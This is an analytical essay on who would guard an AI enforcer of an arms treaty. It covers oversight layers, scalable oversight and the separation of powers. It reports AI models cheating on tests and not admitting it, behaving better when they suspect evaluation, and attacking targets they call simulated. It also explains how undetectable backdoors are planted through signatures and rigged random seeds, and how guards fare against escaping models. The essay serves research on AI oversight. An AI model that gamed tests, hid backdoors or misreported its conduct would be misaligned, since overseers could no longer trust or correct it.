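Anthropic faced a version of this choice in the constitution for its general-access Claude models, which it published in January 2026 and uses in training. When aims conflict, Claude should generally put safety first and ethics second. Safety here means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development. Anthropic gives it priority because current models may hold mistaken beliefs or flawed values, and people must be able to find and correct these errors. Claude may still object openly and refuse to take part in what it thinks is wrong, but it should not lie, sabotage or escape to prevent its own correction. Anthropic accepts that this will lead to worse outcomes in some cases where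 resistance would have been right.

This compromise is sensible for an assistant, because declining a task usually leaves the world as it was, but it suits an enforcer less well. If the machine has already cut off A's computing power, declining an order to restore it keeps the punishment in force, so refusing has the same effect as resisting. A and B would also each claim to be the "appropriate" overseer whenever they disagreed, a problem Anthropic mostly avoids by being one company.

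The constitution's reason for putting oversight first would no longer apply if people could establish that a machine's values were good. A and B would need to establish this before handing over any power, even though a rival might have tampered with the machine.

### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Suppose A trains the model that recognises launchers in satellite images, and B may examine it for as long as it likes. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, for some models, B has no feasible way to tell whether A has planted a backdoor. Their example is a bank that pays a firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm could then sell applicants tiny changes to their forms, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, that guarantee approval.

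The definition uses three procedures. Train, the honest one, produces a classifier *h*, which labels every input +1 or −1. Backdoor, the dishonest one, produces a different classifier *g* and a secret key. Activate uses the key to turn any input *x* into an almost identical input *x*′ that *g* labels the opposite way, so that *g*(*x*′) = −*g*(*x*). The backdoor is undetectable if nobody without the key can tell *g* from *h* in a feasible amount of computing time. In the launcher case, *x* is a picture that the model labels as a launcher, and the model labels *x*′, the same picture with a few pixels altered, as a decoy.

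One of their results applies to every classifier, provided that B can only submit inputs and see the answers. It relies on digital signatures, which software companies use to prove that a file is theirs. Anyone can check a signature, but only the holder of the key can make one. The altered classifier checks the fine detail of each image for a valid signature and reverses its answer when it finds one. B would have to forge a signature to find even one image on which the altered and original classifiers differ, and it can't do that if the signature scheme is secure. Seeing A's doctored images pass won't help B make a new one.

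B might notice the signature check if it could read the model's code. But for two simple kinds of neural network, Goldwasser and colleagues built backdoors that stay hidden from an inspector who has all the weights and training data. A runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and cheats only in picking the program's starting random numbers. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice. For one kind of neural network, these problems involve lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For the other, the problem is finding a tightly connected group that someone has hidden in a random network. Nobody has proved that these problems are hard, and a fast way to solve them could expose the backdoors.

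Both kinds of network are far simpler than the models that would run an enforcer, so the stronger result does not show that A could hide a backdoor in one of those models from an inspector with full access. Goldwasser and colleagues also think that a cruder backdoor, planted by slipping bad examples into the training data, would probably be detectable. But B cannot assume that a thorough enough inspection will always show whether a model from A has a backdoor.

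B would do better to deny A the opportunity. B could supply the random numbers, or the two states could generate them jointly with a protocol that neither can rig alone. A could then prove that it had run the agreed program, but such a proof takes considerably more work than the training, and the method is much harder to apply when A contributes expertise as well as computing power. Repairs after the fact are less dependable. The signature backdoors can survive further training by B. Adding random noise to each image may disrupt A's alterations if B knows how large they can be, but A can plan around noise that it expects. B would therefore have to base its confidence mainly on watching A's engineers work.

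### Models that recognise tests

Someone has to plant a backdoor, but a machine whose aims went wrong in training could pass its tests without any sabotage, if it can detect when it is being tested and behaves well only then. Volkswagen sold diesel cars that did this in emissions tests, with only a simple program, until regulators exposed them in 2015.

AI models are now good at noticing tests. In December 2026 UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that let people oversee a model are weakening. The technical paper behind it, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had anticipated. In one pre-deployment test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96 percent of the episodes, according to a Chinese news summary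 of the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The figure does not measure how often the model concluded that it was in a test, or whether it then behaved differently. The suspicion was also correct every time, and a careful official in the same position might wonder whether they were being tested.

Anthropic's own audit comes closer to measuring an effect. Its investigators used tools that read a model's internal states, and a judge model then scored each transcript for whether awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. The judge found this in 43 percent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company did not report whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to behave the same way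 whether or not it thinks it is being tested.

In a small experiment, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave models a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut 34 percent of the time, but only 7 percent when the prompt began with a line explaining that the task measured behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, which went from 57 to 53 percent. These figures come from a single task, and peralice calls the work, which took a couple of days, very tentative. Telling a model about a test is also different from leaving it to guess. Still, the drop from 34 to 7 percent is large, and B should fear an enforcer that behaves better when told it is being tested.

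The July incident led to a dispute over the same point. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, and XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is due to better training or greater awareness of being tested. Either would produce a cleaner record. Asking the model does not help much. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models AISI tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and most would not admit it. Reading a model's written reasoning is also becoming less informative. 凤凰网 reports that, without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The earlier models AISI tested could solve only problems that would take about 6 minutes.

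Models can also make the opposite mistake and take real life for a test, so an enforcer with this fault might treat a real crisis as a drill. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the July incident in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The paper found similar results in other companies' models, and it advises evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

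More testing could help B, depending on how a bad enforcer behaves when it is unsure whether it is being tested. Suppose it behaves well whenever it suspects a test and badly otherwise, and that it suspects 96 of every 100 tests. Its chance of passing 100 independent tests is 0.96¹⁰⁰, or about 1.7 percent. If B started with even odds that the enforcer was bad, a clean record would lower its estimate to below 2 percent, far under the 24 percent it could tolerate in the earlier example. But if a bad enforcer misbehaves only when it is certain that nobody is testing it, it will pass every test that leaves it in any doubt, and B's estimate will stay at 50 percent no matter how many of those tests B runs.

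Developers know this and look for other evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed in its models. Besides tests, the report relies on experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, and a review of how the company trained its models. One limitation it lists is that the models may be aware of being evaluated more often than the company believes. Much of the evidence comes from having been present while the model was made, so if A built the enforcer, B would have that evidence only if A had let B's inspectors in from the start.

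## What each added layer of oversight must be trusted to do

B may never be able to show that the enforcer needs no guard, so it may rely on the inspectorate and the council from the earlier example. A and B must then trust these bodies too, though perhaps with less than they would have to entrust to an unwatched enforcer. Whether another layer of oversight is worth adding depends on how much less trust it needs and what new risks it brings.

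O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, a set of excerpts from her radio lectures, argues that even elaborate safeguards ultimately rest on trust, and that the question of who guards the guardians has no complete answer. Only a proof leaves nothing to take on trust. Shapiro (1987), in *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust*, studies the rules, entry restrictions, policing and insurance that societies use to protect trust between strangers. According to Shapiro, these safeguards create new opportunities for abuse, and people sometimes respond to a failure of trust by placing even more trust in others.

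### Trust to act, to report and to compute

States must trust a machine that is allowed to cut off A's computing power to act properly, because if it abuses that power, it does the harm before anyone can object. They must trust an inspectorate that may only publish its findings to report truthfully. A false accusation does little harm until somebody acts on it, which gives A time to answer, but a false all-clear can protect a cheat for years. States need the least trust when they rely on someone only to compute one thing that others can check. Even if the person who says that 8,051 is 83 times 97 is a liar in A's pay, B risks nothing by listening, because it can multiply the two numbers itself.

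A chain of oversight can exploit these differences by giving each layer a smaller and simpler task than the layer below. For the launcher agreement, it might work like this:

1. The enforcer searches every satellite image, decides which objects are launchers and cuts off computing power to a state that has more than 100. A and B trust it to act.
2. An inspectorate examines only the images behind each penalty and publishes whether it agrees. A and B trust it to report.
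3. A short program computes a fingerprint of each image file, a string of characters that changes if anything in the file changes. Matching fingerprints confirm that the inspectorate saw the same images as the enforcer. A and B can each run the program on their own computers.

AI researchers have proposed something similar for training. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes two methods, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling, that split a judgement too hard for people into simpler ones they can supervise and recombine.

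The fingerprint program needs almost no trust, but it also establishes very little. It can't check whether an object is a launcher or whether the satellite photographed the right valley. No layer in this chain looks at the images in which the enforcer found nothing. If A has rigged the enforcer to overlook A's own launchers, the chain could miss it, because every fingerprint will match and every penalty may still be sound.

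The inspectorate could cover this gap by examining a random sample of the cleared images. If A has hidden 40 launchers, each visible in one image, an inspectorate that never misses a launcher and checks 5 percent of the images has an 87 percent chance of finding at least one. If A has hidden only one launcher, the chance of finding it is 5 percent. A small sample can therefore expose large-scale abuse, but reliably catching a single serious breach requires a search almost as thorough as the enforcer's own.

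An overseer also needs less trust if it can act in only one direction. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes an AI component that learns from the decisions of the person responsible for an AI agent. The component may refuse the agent's requests, narrow them or demand further approval, but only the person may approve them. This works well where a wrong refusal causes nothing worse than delay. An overseer that can only block penalties is more dangerous, because whoever corrupts it can break the agreement without punishment.

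### How many layers are worth having

Suppose an enforcer has a 10 percent chance of attempting an abuse before A and B replace it with a new version, and each layer of oversight lets through 20 percent of the abuses that reach it. One layer leaves a risk of 2 percent, two layers leave 0.4 percent, and *n* layers leave 10% × 0.2ⁿ. On these figures alone, A and B could make the risk as small as they liked by adding layers.

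But a layer can also leak secrets, sabotage the enforcer or make false accusations. If each layer adds a 1 percent risk, the total risk with *n* layers is 10% × 0.2ⁿ + 1% × *n*.

| Layers | Abuse that gets past every layer | Risk the layers add | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| 1 | 2% | 1% | 3% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 2% | 2.4% |
| 3 | 0.08% | 3% | 3.08% |

The first layer removes 8 percentage points of risk and adds 1. The second removes 1.6 points, which is still more than the 1 it adds, but the third removes only 0.32. Two layers are therefore best. No number of layers brings the risk to zero, but A and B don't need it to, since B could accept a risk of up to about 24 percent in the earlier example.

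The calculation makes several assumptions:

- Every layer looks for the abuse itself. A council that only audits the inspectorate's accounts would not catch what an honest inspectorate had missed.
- The layers fail independently, so an abuse that fools one is no likelier to fool the next. Real guardians often miss the same things for the same reason, which makes extra layers worth less.
- A leak is as bad as an abuse by the enforcer, and the risks simply add up.
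- Nobody catches the harm that the layers do.

If we relax the last assumption so that each layer also stops four-fifths of the abuses by the layers below it, every added layer reduces the total risk, but by less each time. The total risk is 3 percent with one layer, 1.6 percent with two and 1.32 percent with three, and it never falls below 1.25 percent. Of that 1.25 percent, 1 percent comes from the last guardian, whom nobody oversees.

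A and B would gain more by making each layer safer. If each layer added a risk of 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, three layers would be best under the original assumptions, with a total risk of 0.38 percent. This is a good reason to trust overseers with less, since an inspectorate that can't switch anything off has fewer ways to do harm.

Real guards bring risks of their own. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts called for more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that extra security forces can increase the risks they are meant to reduce. Bunn and Sagan, in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, cite a database in which guards committed 41 percent of the insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites. That figure doesn't count the thefts that guards prevented, so it doesn't show that the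 sites would be safer without them. Bunn and Sagan also recount the death of Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, whose residence received extra security staff in 1984 after a series of death threats. On October 31, two of her bodyguards, a long-serving favourite and a recent recruit, killed her.

A layer may also let through more than its makers believe. The maker of a portal monitor, a gate that detects nuclear material, gave a security expert a sample it was confident the gate would catch. Bunn and Sagan report that he carried the sample through undetected three times out of five. If each layer in the example let through 60 percent instead of 20, three layers would be best, and the remaining risk would be 5.16 percent.

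The right number of guards depends heavily on figures that nobody knows well. In one of Sagan's models, a lone guard is 75 percent effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, because people leave work to one another. A force of six is then useless. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, multiplies instead of subtracting, so that each added guard leaves the others 85 percent as effective as before. The force then does much better, and its effectiveness never falls to zero. If the figure is 95 percent, the force becomes almost perfect.

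Bunn found no public data to decide between these curves. He adds that a larger force can follow a two-person rule, under which nobody is ever alone where one traitor could cause a catastrophe. He recommends learning more from mock attacks, which American nuclear sites already stage. A and B could similarly stage abuses and count how many each layer catches, though guards who know about an exercise may be unusually alert.

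### Copies that supervise copies

Many of the overseers would probably be machines too, because people are too slow to review everything an enforcer does. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) gives the most detailed account of how this might work. It examines whether an institution run by artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, could pursue the same goals for millions of years. One of its examples is enforcing a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction.

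A working enforcer has to keep learning, and what it learns may change its goals, even though a stored copy of the approved version stays the same. After studying A's decoys for ten years, the enforcer knows far more than the version A and B approved, and its goals may also be different. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes several remedies for this drift.

The institution can reset a machine to a well-tested state as often as the work allows. Frequent resets give the machine less time to change, so testers need to study only short stretches of its behaviour. When work requires long experience, copies that have learned less supervise those that have learned more. For example, a machine might spend months developing a new way to spot decoys, while copies that have spent much less time on the problem approve or reject each design. These supervisors couldn't judge every step, but they might stop anything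 catastrophic.

For a difficult decision, the institution starts several fresh copies of the original and gives each the evidence in a different order. If their verdicts differ, the order has influenced them. The institution also keeps testing machines in simulated crises, most often where the stakes are highest.

Supervisors can judge a machine's loyalty by asking whether it still has the right goal, or only whether it intends to do what a central interpreter of that goal would want. For complex goals, *AGI and Lock-in* tentatively prefers the second check. Supervisors then need to establish only that the machine predicts the interpreter's answers well and is motivated to follow them, so again they have to be trusted to do less. The drawback is that everything depends on the interpreter. The institution could use several interpreters and have them settle their disagreements before anyone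 acts.

The proposal has limits, most of which *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges. Testers can't produce every input, because some situations last too long to simulate and others are easy to recognise but infeasible to create, such as one containing the factors of an enormous number. A disloyal machine could behave well until it meets such an input, as a model with a signature backdoor would. Supervisors could watch the machine whenever something unprecedented appears, or read its internal states, but nobody knows how readable future machines will be. Testers may also drift when they see the information that changed the machine under test. If even a few of them notice, they can raise the alarm and have everyone reset.

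The supervisors also need to be about as capable as the machines they supervise. An institution can arrange this by never improving its AI, or by having several fast testers check each decision of a machine that is only slightly stronger than they are. Most importantly, the proposal assumes that somebody has already built a machine with the right goals, and then explains how to preserve them. If A rigged the original, every supervising copy would contain A's backdoor too. A and B also might not have the dominant position that the institution in the proposal uses to fend off rivals.

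### Overseers weaker than what they oversee

An enforcer that grows more capable will eventually surpass its overseers. Researchers call methods for such cases scalable oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says a core gap in this work is that nobody has verified the aims of the AI systems that do the overseeing. The paper also calls for quantifying how reliable nested oversight is, where less capable systems oversee more capable ones.

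In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) made a first attempt to estimate how likely oversight is to succeed. They had language models play four games in which a guard tries to stop an opponent called Houdini. They measured skill in Elo points, as in chess, where a player with a 400-point lead should win about ten games in eleven. For general skill, they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. They worked out how well a model plays each role at a given level of general skill, then estimated the chance of successful oversight when Houdini's general skill is 400 points above the guard's.

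| Game | The guard's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group by discussion and voting | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault that Houdini has put into a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

The result for Debate is hardly better than chance, since a judge who guessed would be right half the time. In the other games, random play almost never wins. The estimates fall further as Houdini gets stronger.

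Whether greater skill helps the guard or the cheat more depends on the game. In Debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, Houdini gained more than the guard, mainly because stronger models more often wrote a backdoor that worked. They were no better at getting a working backdoor past the guard. A and B should therefore choose an overseer's task as carefully as they choose the overseer, and look for tasks in which skill helps the guard more than the cheat.

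The games are much simpler than an enforcer's work, the Houdinis misbehaved because they were instructed to, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. So the differences between the games are more useful than the exact percentages, which depend on fitted lines and on assumptions about how oversight adds up over several steps.

In nested oversight, a trusted model vets a slightly stronger one, which then vets one that is stronger still. Every step has to succeed, because one mistake can put a bad guardian in charge of vetting all the guardians after it. In the layer calculation above, by contrast, a single layer that caught an abuse was enough to stop it.

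Under the formula that Engels and colleagues use, small steps are worth this risk only where guarding is easier than deceiving. In a game that favours neither side at equal skill, a guard facing a 400-point gap wins about 9 percent of the time. If the gap is split into two steps of 200 points, each step succeeds 24 percent of the time, but both succeed only 6 percent of the time. If the game instead gives guards a 400-point advantage at equal skill, a single step succeeds half the time and both smaller steps succeed 58 percent of the time.

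Each new round of oversight also brings a new risk of failure. If each round fails with probability *p*, the chance of still having control after *k* rounds is (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The best arrangement in the layer example left a 2.4 percent risk for each version of the enforcer. At that rate, the chance of having lost control after 29 versions would be slightly over 50 percent.

### What a system cannot prove about itself

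O'Neill's exception for proofs suggests a more ambitious way to end the regress. If an overseer could prove that all its own conclusions were reliable, nobody would need to check it. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 is an obstacle to such a proof. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) shows how the theorem affects machines that approve the construction of similar machines.

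An enforcer could be designed to act only when it has proved, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. Before handing over to a new version that works the same way, it would have to prove that the new version will be safe. It can't foresee every action the new version will take, so it would need the general principle that whatever T proves is true. It would have to prove that principle in T, the only system it has.

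By Löb's theorem, a formal system T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true" only when T proves S. If T could prove this for every statement, it could prove it for "0 = 1", and would then prove that 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore can't prove that everything it proves is true.

The theorem follows from Kurt Gödel's earlier result that no consistent system capable of ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Suppose that T proves "if T proves S, then S is true". If we add to T the assumption that S is false, the enlarged system can prove that T doesn't prove S. This amounts to proving its own consistency, because the new assumption contradicts T only if T proves S. By Gödel's result, the enlarged system must be inconsistent. So the assumption that S is false contradicts T, which means that T proves S.

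Even if a system could prove its own consistency, the proof would be poor evidence. As the lecture notes *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* explain, an inconsistent system proves everything, including its own consistency. The difficulty remains when computing resources are limited, because *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for systems with limited memory and processing speed.

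A stronger system can prove that T is trustworthy, but it can't prove the same about itself, so it needs a still stronger one. This is an exact form of the regress of guardians. It is worse than the chain for the launcher agreement, where each layer had a simpler task and needed less trust, because each verifier here has to assume more than the system it certifies. Anyone who doubts T therefore has at least as much reason to doubt the verifier.

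The theorem applies only to trusting proofs in general before seeing them. A and B can still check particular proofs, which a short program can do. *Working through a small tiling result* describes an attempt to use this, in which a machine checks each successor when it appears instead of proving beforehand that all future proofs will be sound. An inspectorate could likewise check every penalty without certifying the enforcer as a whole.

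The researcher Stuart Armstrong observed that the obstacle also disappears for agents that reason with probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses this to show that some idealised agents would have no reason to modify themselves. One result assumes that the world rewards agents only for what they do, not how they think, and that an agent's separate choices never work against one another. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent trusts itself only through a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its decisions are good.

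Real institutions have never had a proof of their own reliability. Auditors sample invoices and courts hear witnesses until they have enough confidence to act, which is all the bargain between A and B requires. "Stronger" here means able to prove more, not more intelligent, so Löb's theorem doesn't rule out people overseeing a machine cleverer than they are. But if a supplier offers an enforcer with its own proof that all its proofs are sound, A and B should ask for other evidence.

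## Dividing the enforcer's powers

The inspectorate and the council watch an enforcer that can detect, judge and punish by itself. A and B could also split these powers among three bodies, so that one counts launchers, another judges whether the count shows a breach and a third cuts off the computing power. This is separation of powers, and if it works, premise 1 of the regress is false.

### Division and duplication

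The classic argument for dividing power is in Book XI of Montesquieu's *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748). Montesquieu observes that people with power tend to push it as far as it will go, and concludes that power has to check power. He distinguishes the power to make laws, the power to carry out public decisions and the power to judge crimes and disputes. A ruler who both makes and executes the laws can write tyrannical laws and enforce them tyrannically. A judge who also makes the law can decide cases as he likes, and a judge who commands the police can behave like an oppressor. A machine that both defined "launcher" and punished violations could decide that A's fuel trucks were launchers and cut off A's computing power the same day.

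Giving the same powers to more people doesn't divide them in this sense. Montesquieu mentions the Molossi, an ancient people who didn't know how to limit their king's power and so appointed two kings, which weakened the state more than it weakened the monarchy. Rome once chose ten men to write a code of laws and suspended every other office while they worked. The ten held all three powers, never called the senate or the people together, and ruled as cruelly as the last king. Thomas Jefferson complained that Virginia's legislature had absorbed the other two branches, and wrote that 173 despots would be as oppressive as one. Ten copies of an enforcer, each able to detect, judge and punish, would have the same defect as Rome's ten lawgivers.

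Dividing an enforcer's powers makes it harder to punish an innocent state but easier to spare a guilty one. Suppose, for illustration, that a single enforcer has a 10 percent chance of being corrupt. Someone who wants it to punish an innocent state, or to spare a guilty one, then has a 10 percent chance of success. If detection, judgement and punishment are given to three separate bodies, each with an independent 10 percent chance of being corrupt, punishing an innocent state requires all three to be corrupt, which has a probability of 0.1³, or 0.1 percent. But one corrupt body is enough to spare a guilty state, and the chance that at least one is corrupt is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent.

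Division therefore makes wrongful punishment a hundred times less likely and wrongful leniency nearly three times more likely. Adding a second detector that can bring a case on its own would reduce the chance of wrongful leniency to about 20 percent. It would also lead to more false accusations, but the judge and the punisher could still reject them, so the chance of wrongful punishment would rise only to 0.19 percent. A and B would do well to have several detectors that can each bring a case alone, and to divide the power to act on a case between the judge and the punisher.

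The separation doesn't have to be complete. Opponents of the proposed United States constitution complained that it mixed the three branches. James Madison replied in *The Federalist 47* (1788) that Montesquieu's own model, Britain, mixed them too, since the king could reject laws and appointed the judges. Madison took Montesquieu to object only when those who hold all the power of one branch also hold all the power of another. He also reviewed the constitutions of the American states and found none that kept the branches fully apart, even where the text declared that they should be forever separate.

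Montesquieu distinguished the power to resolve, which is to order something on one's own authority, from the power to reject, which is only to annul what somebody else has ordered. This distinction helps in deciding which mixtures of powers are safe. If the launcher tribunal can reject a penalty but not order one, corrupting it could let a guilty state escape punishment but could not get an innocent one punished.

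### Why written limits are not enough

A treaty could state exactly what each body may do. Madison, in *The Federalist 48* (1788), calls such limits "parchment barriers" and describes two states in which they failed. Virginia's constitution barred anyone from exercising more than one of the three powers of government, but judges and executive officers depended on the legislature for their pay, and some also needed its support to keep their jobs. The legislature then decided cases that belonged in court. Pennsylvania had a Council of Censors, whose duties included checking whether the branches had kept to their limits. It reported in the 1780s that the legislature had flagrantly broken the constitution, for example by changing judges' salaries, which the constitution required to be fixed. The council gave Pennsylvania a way to find out about violations, but only after they had happened.

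In *The Federalist 51* (1788), Madison proposes to structure government so that each branch is protected from the others. Each branch should have "a will of its own", so its members should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others. No branch should control another's pay. Above all, each branch's members need the constitutional means and a personal motive to resist encroachment. Madison expects ambition to supply the motive, because officials who enjoy their power will defend the office that gives it to them.

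Machines fit the last requirement badly. A model trained to judge launcher disputes may not care whether another system takes over its work. Developers could try to train it to care, but people who work on safety are trying to avoid building AI that fights to keep its authority. It would be safer to rely on the states to defend the systems' authority. If B runs the system that searches for A's launchers, B has a strong reason to protest when someone tampers with it. B also has a reason to report launchers that don't exist, so it must not run the tribunal as well.

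### Who decides when the parts disagree?

If the tribunal clears A, the body that controls the penalty may suspect that A bribed the tribunal and punish A anyway. The tribunal would call this illegal, and the punishing body would answer that the treaty doesn't require it to respect a corrupt verdict. By Hobbes's reasoning, somebody has to settle such a quarrel, and whoever does so is the real sovereign. A and B would then have divided the enforcer's powers only to reunite them in an umpire, who would need a guard.

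Madison faces the same difficulty in *Federalist No. 49*, since the branches are equals and none has a superior right to set the boundaries between them. Jefferson had suggested that any two of the three, each by a two-thirds vote, could call a convention to correct breaches of the constitution. Madison wanted to allow such appeals to the people on great occasions but thought them a poor regular remedy. They would not help when two branches combined against the third, and frequent appeals would weaken the respect that a government needs to be stable. He also thought the legislature was the branch most likely to overstep, and its popular members would win seats in the convention and judge their own case. Such an appeal would be even harder to arrange between states, because A and B have no common public.

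The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave a more direct answer to Hobbes in *The Concept of Law* (1961). He argued that a legal system needs officials who share a practice of using certain tests to settle what the law is, not a ruler who commands everyone and obeys nobody. British judges apply an act of Parliament because judges in general treat such acts as law and expect one another to do so. Jean Hampton, a philosopher who wrote on Hobbes, included citizens as well. In her account, rulers stay in power only while enough people go along with a convention about who is in charge, and a constitution can give those people an agreed way to withdraw their support, such as an election. Final authority then belongs to the practice, and anyone who departs from it meets resistance from the rest. Myerson's officials, who keep the rules because they expect one another to, are a game-theoretic example.

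Some evidence supports this view. Frederick Schauer (2016), in a book review titled *Guarding the Guardians*, lists countries, including the United Kingdom and the Netherlands, that rely mainly on officials' sense of obligation to keep the constitution, with voters as a further check. Schauer adds that most countries no longer trust this alone, since even conscientious officials find it hard to let a long-term limit block a policy they think is good. The reply does refute Hobbes's claim that there must be an umpire, but it can't create the practice where people have not yet formed one, or preserve it once they disagree about it.

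On July 20, 1932, German President Paul von Hindenburg removed the government of Prussia, the largest German state, by emergency decree and put Chancellor Franz von Papen in charge. Lars Vinx, in his introduction to *The Guardian of the Constitution* (2015), explains that the decree relied partly on a clause allowing the president to take all necessary measures when public security was under severe threat. Prussia sued in a special court for such disputes.

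The jurists Hans Kelsen and Carl Schmitt had already been arguing for several years about who should guard the constitution. Kelsen, who had helped to create Austria's constitutional court, wanted such a court to do it. Schmitt, who argued the national government's side in the Prussian case and later held posts under the Nazis, wanted the president to do it. Schmitt thought ordinary law usually gave clear answers, while constitutional disputes were vague and political, so a court that settled them would be acting as a legislature. Kelsen replied that even ordinary law only limits what a judge may decide and always leaves some choice within those limits, so constitutional cases are not different in kind.

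In October the court tried to give each side something. It allowed Papen to run Prussia for the time being but held that the national government could not remove the Prussian government permanently. The constitution made the president responsible for carrying out the court's rulings, even though his own decree was in dispute. Hindenburg and Papen neither withdrew the decree nor changed it. The court gave its last decisions in February 1933, a few weeks after Hitler became chancellor, and then stopped work without being formally abolished.

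Schauer thinks Kelsen assumed too easily that people would obey a constitutional court. His contrasting example is President Eisenhower, who sent troops to Little Rock to enforce desegregation rulings he thought premature or mistaken. Eisenhower's conduct is an example of Hart's practice working. Schmitt's alternative is no better for the weak. Vinx argues in *Carl Schmitt and the Problem of Constitutional Guardianship* that it does not adequately protect individuals and minorities. A and B would face both problems. A tribunal's verdict against A is worth little if A has to carry it out, and making A the guardian would leave B with nobody to appeal to. Because the two states are enemies, they would start with much less shared practice than Germany had in 1932.

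### The five tasks in two arrangements

States already divide the enforcement of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check countries' nuclear material, and the agency's 35-state Board of Governors decides whether a country has broken its commitments. The Board can refer a case to the United Nations Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force.

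*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty that would divide the work differently. No government has adopted it, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist. The treaty would ban AI training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations, a measure of total computation, and require monitoring and approval for those above 10²². An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the agreement, with a technical body under it.

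| Task | Nuclear weapons | Draft by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the rule | States, by treaty | States, by treaty |
| Detecting a breach | IAEA inspectors, with help from national intelligence | The technical body, American and Chinese inspectors, and national intelligence |
| Judging it | The IAEA Board | The Executive Council |
| Punishing it | The Security Council | The Executive Council, or any state acting alone |
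| Amending the rule | The parties to the NPT, who have never done so | The Executive Council, with smaller changes by the technical body |

People hold all of the offices in the table. Machines help them, and the IAEA uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, but machines make none of the decisions. The record therefore shows how officials and governments behave when they divide enforcement, but not how well an AI system would do any of their jobs.

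The nuclear arrangement separates inspection from punishment, so a biased inspector can't impose sanctions. It also makes enforcement more lenient, as the three-body example would predict. The IAEA Board found North Korea in breach in 1993, but the Security Council first imposed sanctions over the nuclear programme in 2006, after North Korea had left the treaty and tested a bomb. The delay was partly due to a separate deal with the United States. The Council's five permanent members can veto any sanctions, including those against themselves, and in 1946 the Soviet Union refused an American proposal to lift the veto for atomic violations. The same five powers also sit on the IAEA Board, so the two bodies are less separate than they look. States may also act without waiting for either body. In June 2025, Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the day after the Board declared Iran in breach,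 and the United States joined nine days later.

By Madison's tests, the draft by Scher and colleagues hardly separates its two main bodies. The Executive Council appoints the head of the technical body, can recall that person at any time, adopts the budget and can overturn the technical body's decisions. The Council also judges breaches and amends the treaty. The technical body's one independent power is to change certain limits immediately when waiting would be a security risk. Such a change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it, which is a better safeguard than Germany had against Hindenburg's decree.

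The draft divides power mainly between the two members of the Council. Each may veto the technical body's decisions, and the Council can take new action only by consensus. Each runs its own verification, and the technical body may not filter or withhold information from either. A monitored training run needs written approval on site from both an American and a Chinese inspector. The two members are independent rivals, and neither appoints or pays the other, so each has the kind of strong motive to resist the other that Madison thought a division of powers required.

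But the same vetoes make it nearly impossible to judge either country. An inspection of a suspicious site needs the Council's consensus, so the United States could block one on its own soil. It could also block a finding that it had broken the treaty. China's remaining option would be the article on "Protective Actions", which allows any party with credible evidence to sabotage, seize or bomb facilities as a last resort. The Council reviews the attack afterwards, but China could block a finding against itself. Scher and colleagues accept that no treaty can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires, and they set response times in hours and days, hoping that states will wait for a ruling. In a dispute between the two strongest parties, though, a single government would detect, judge and punish the alleged violation.

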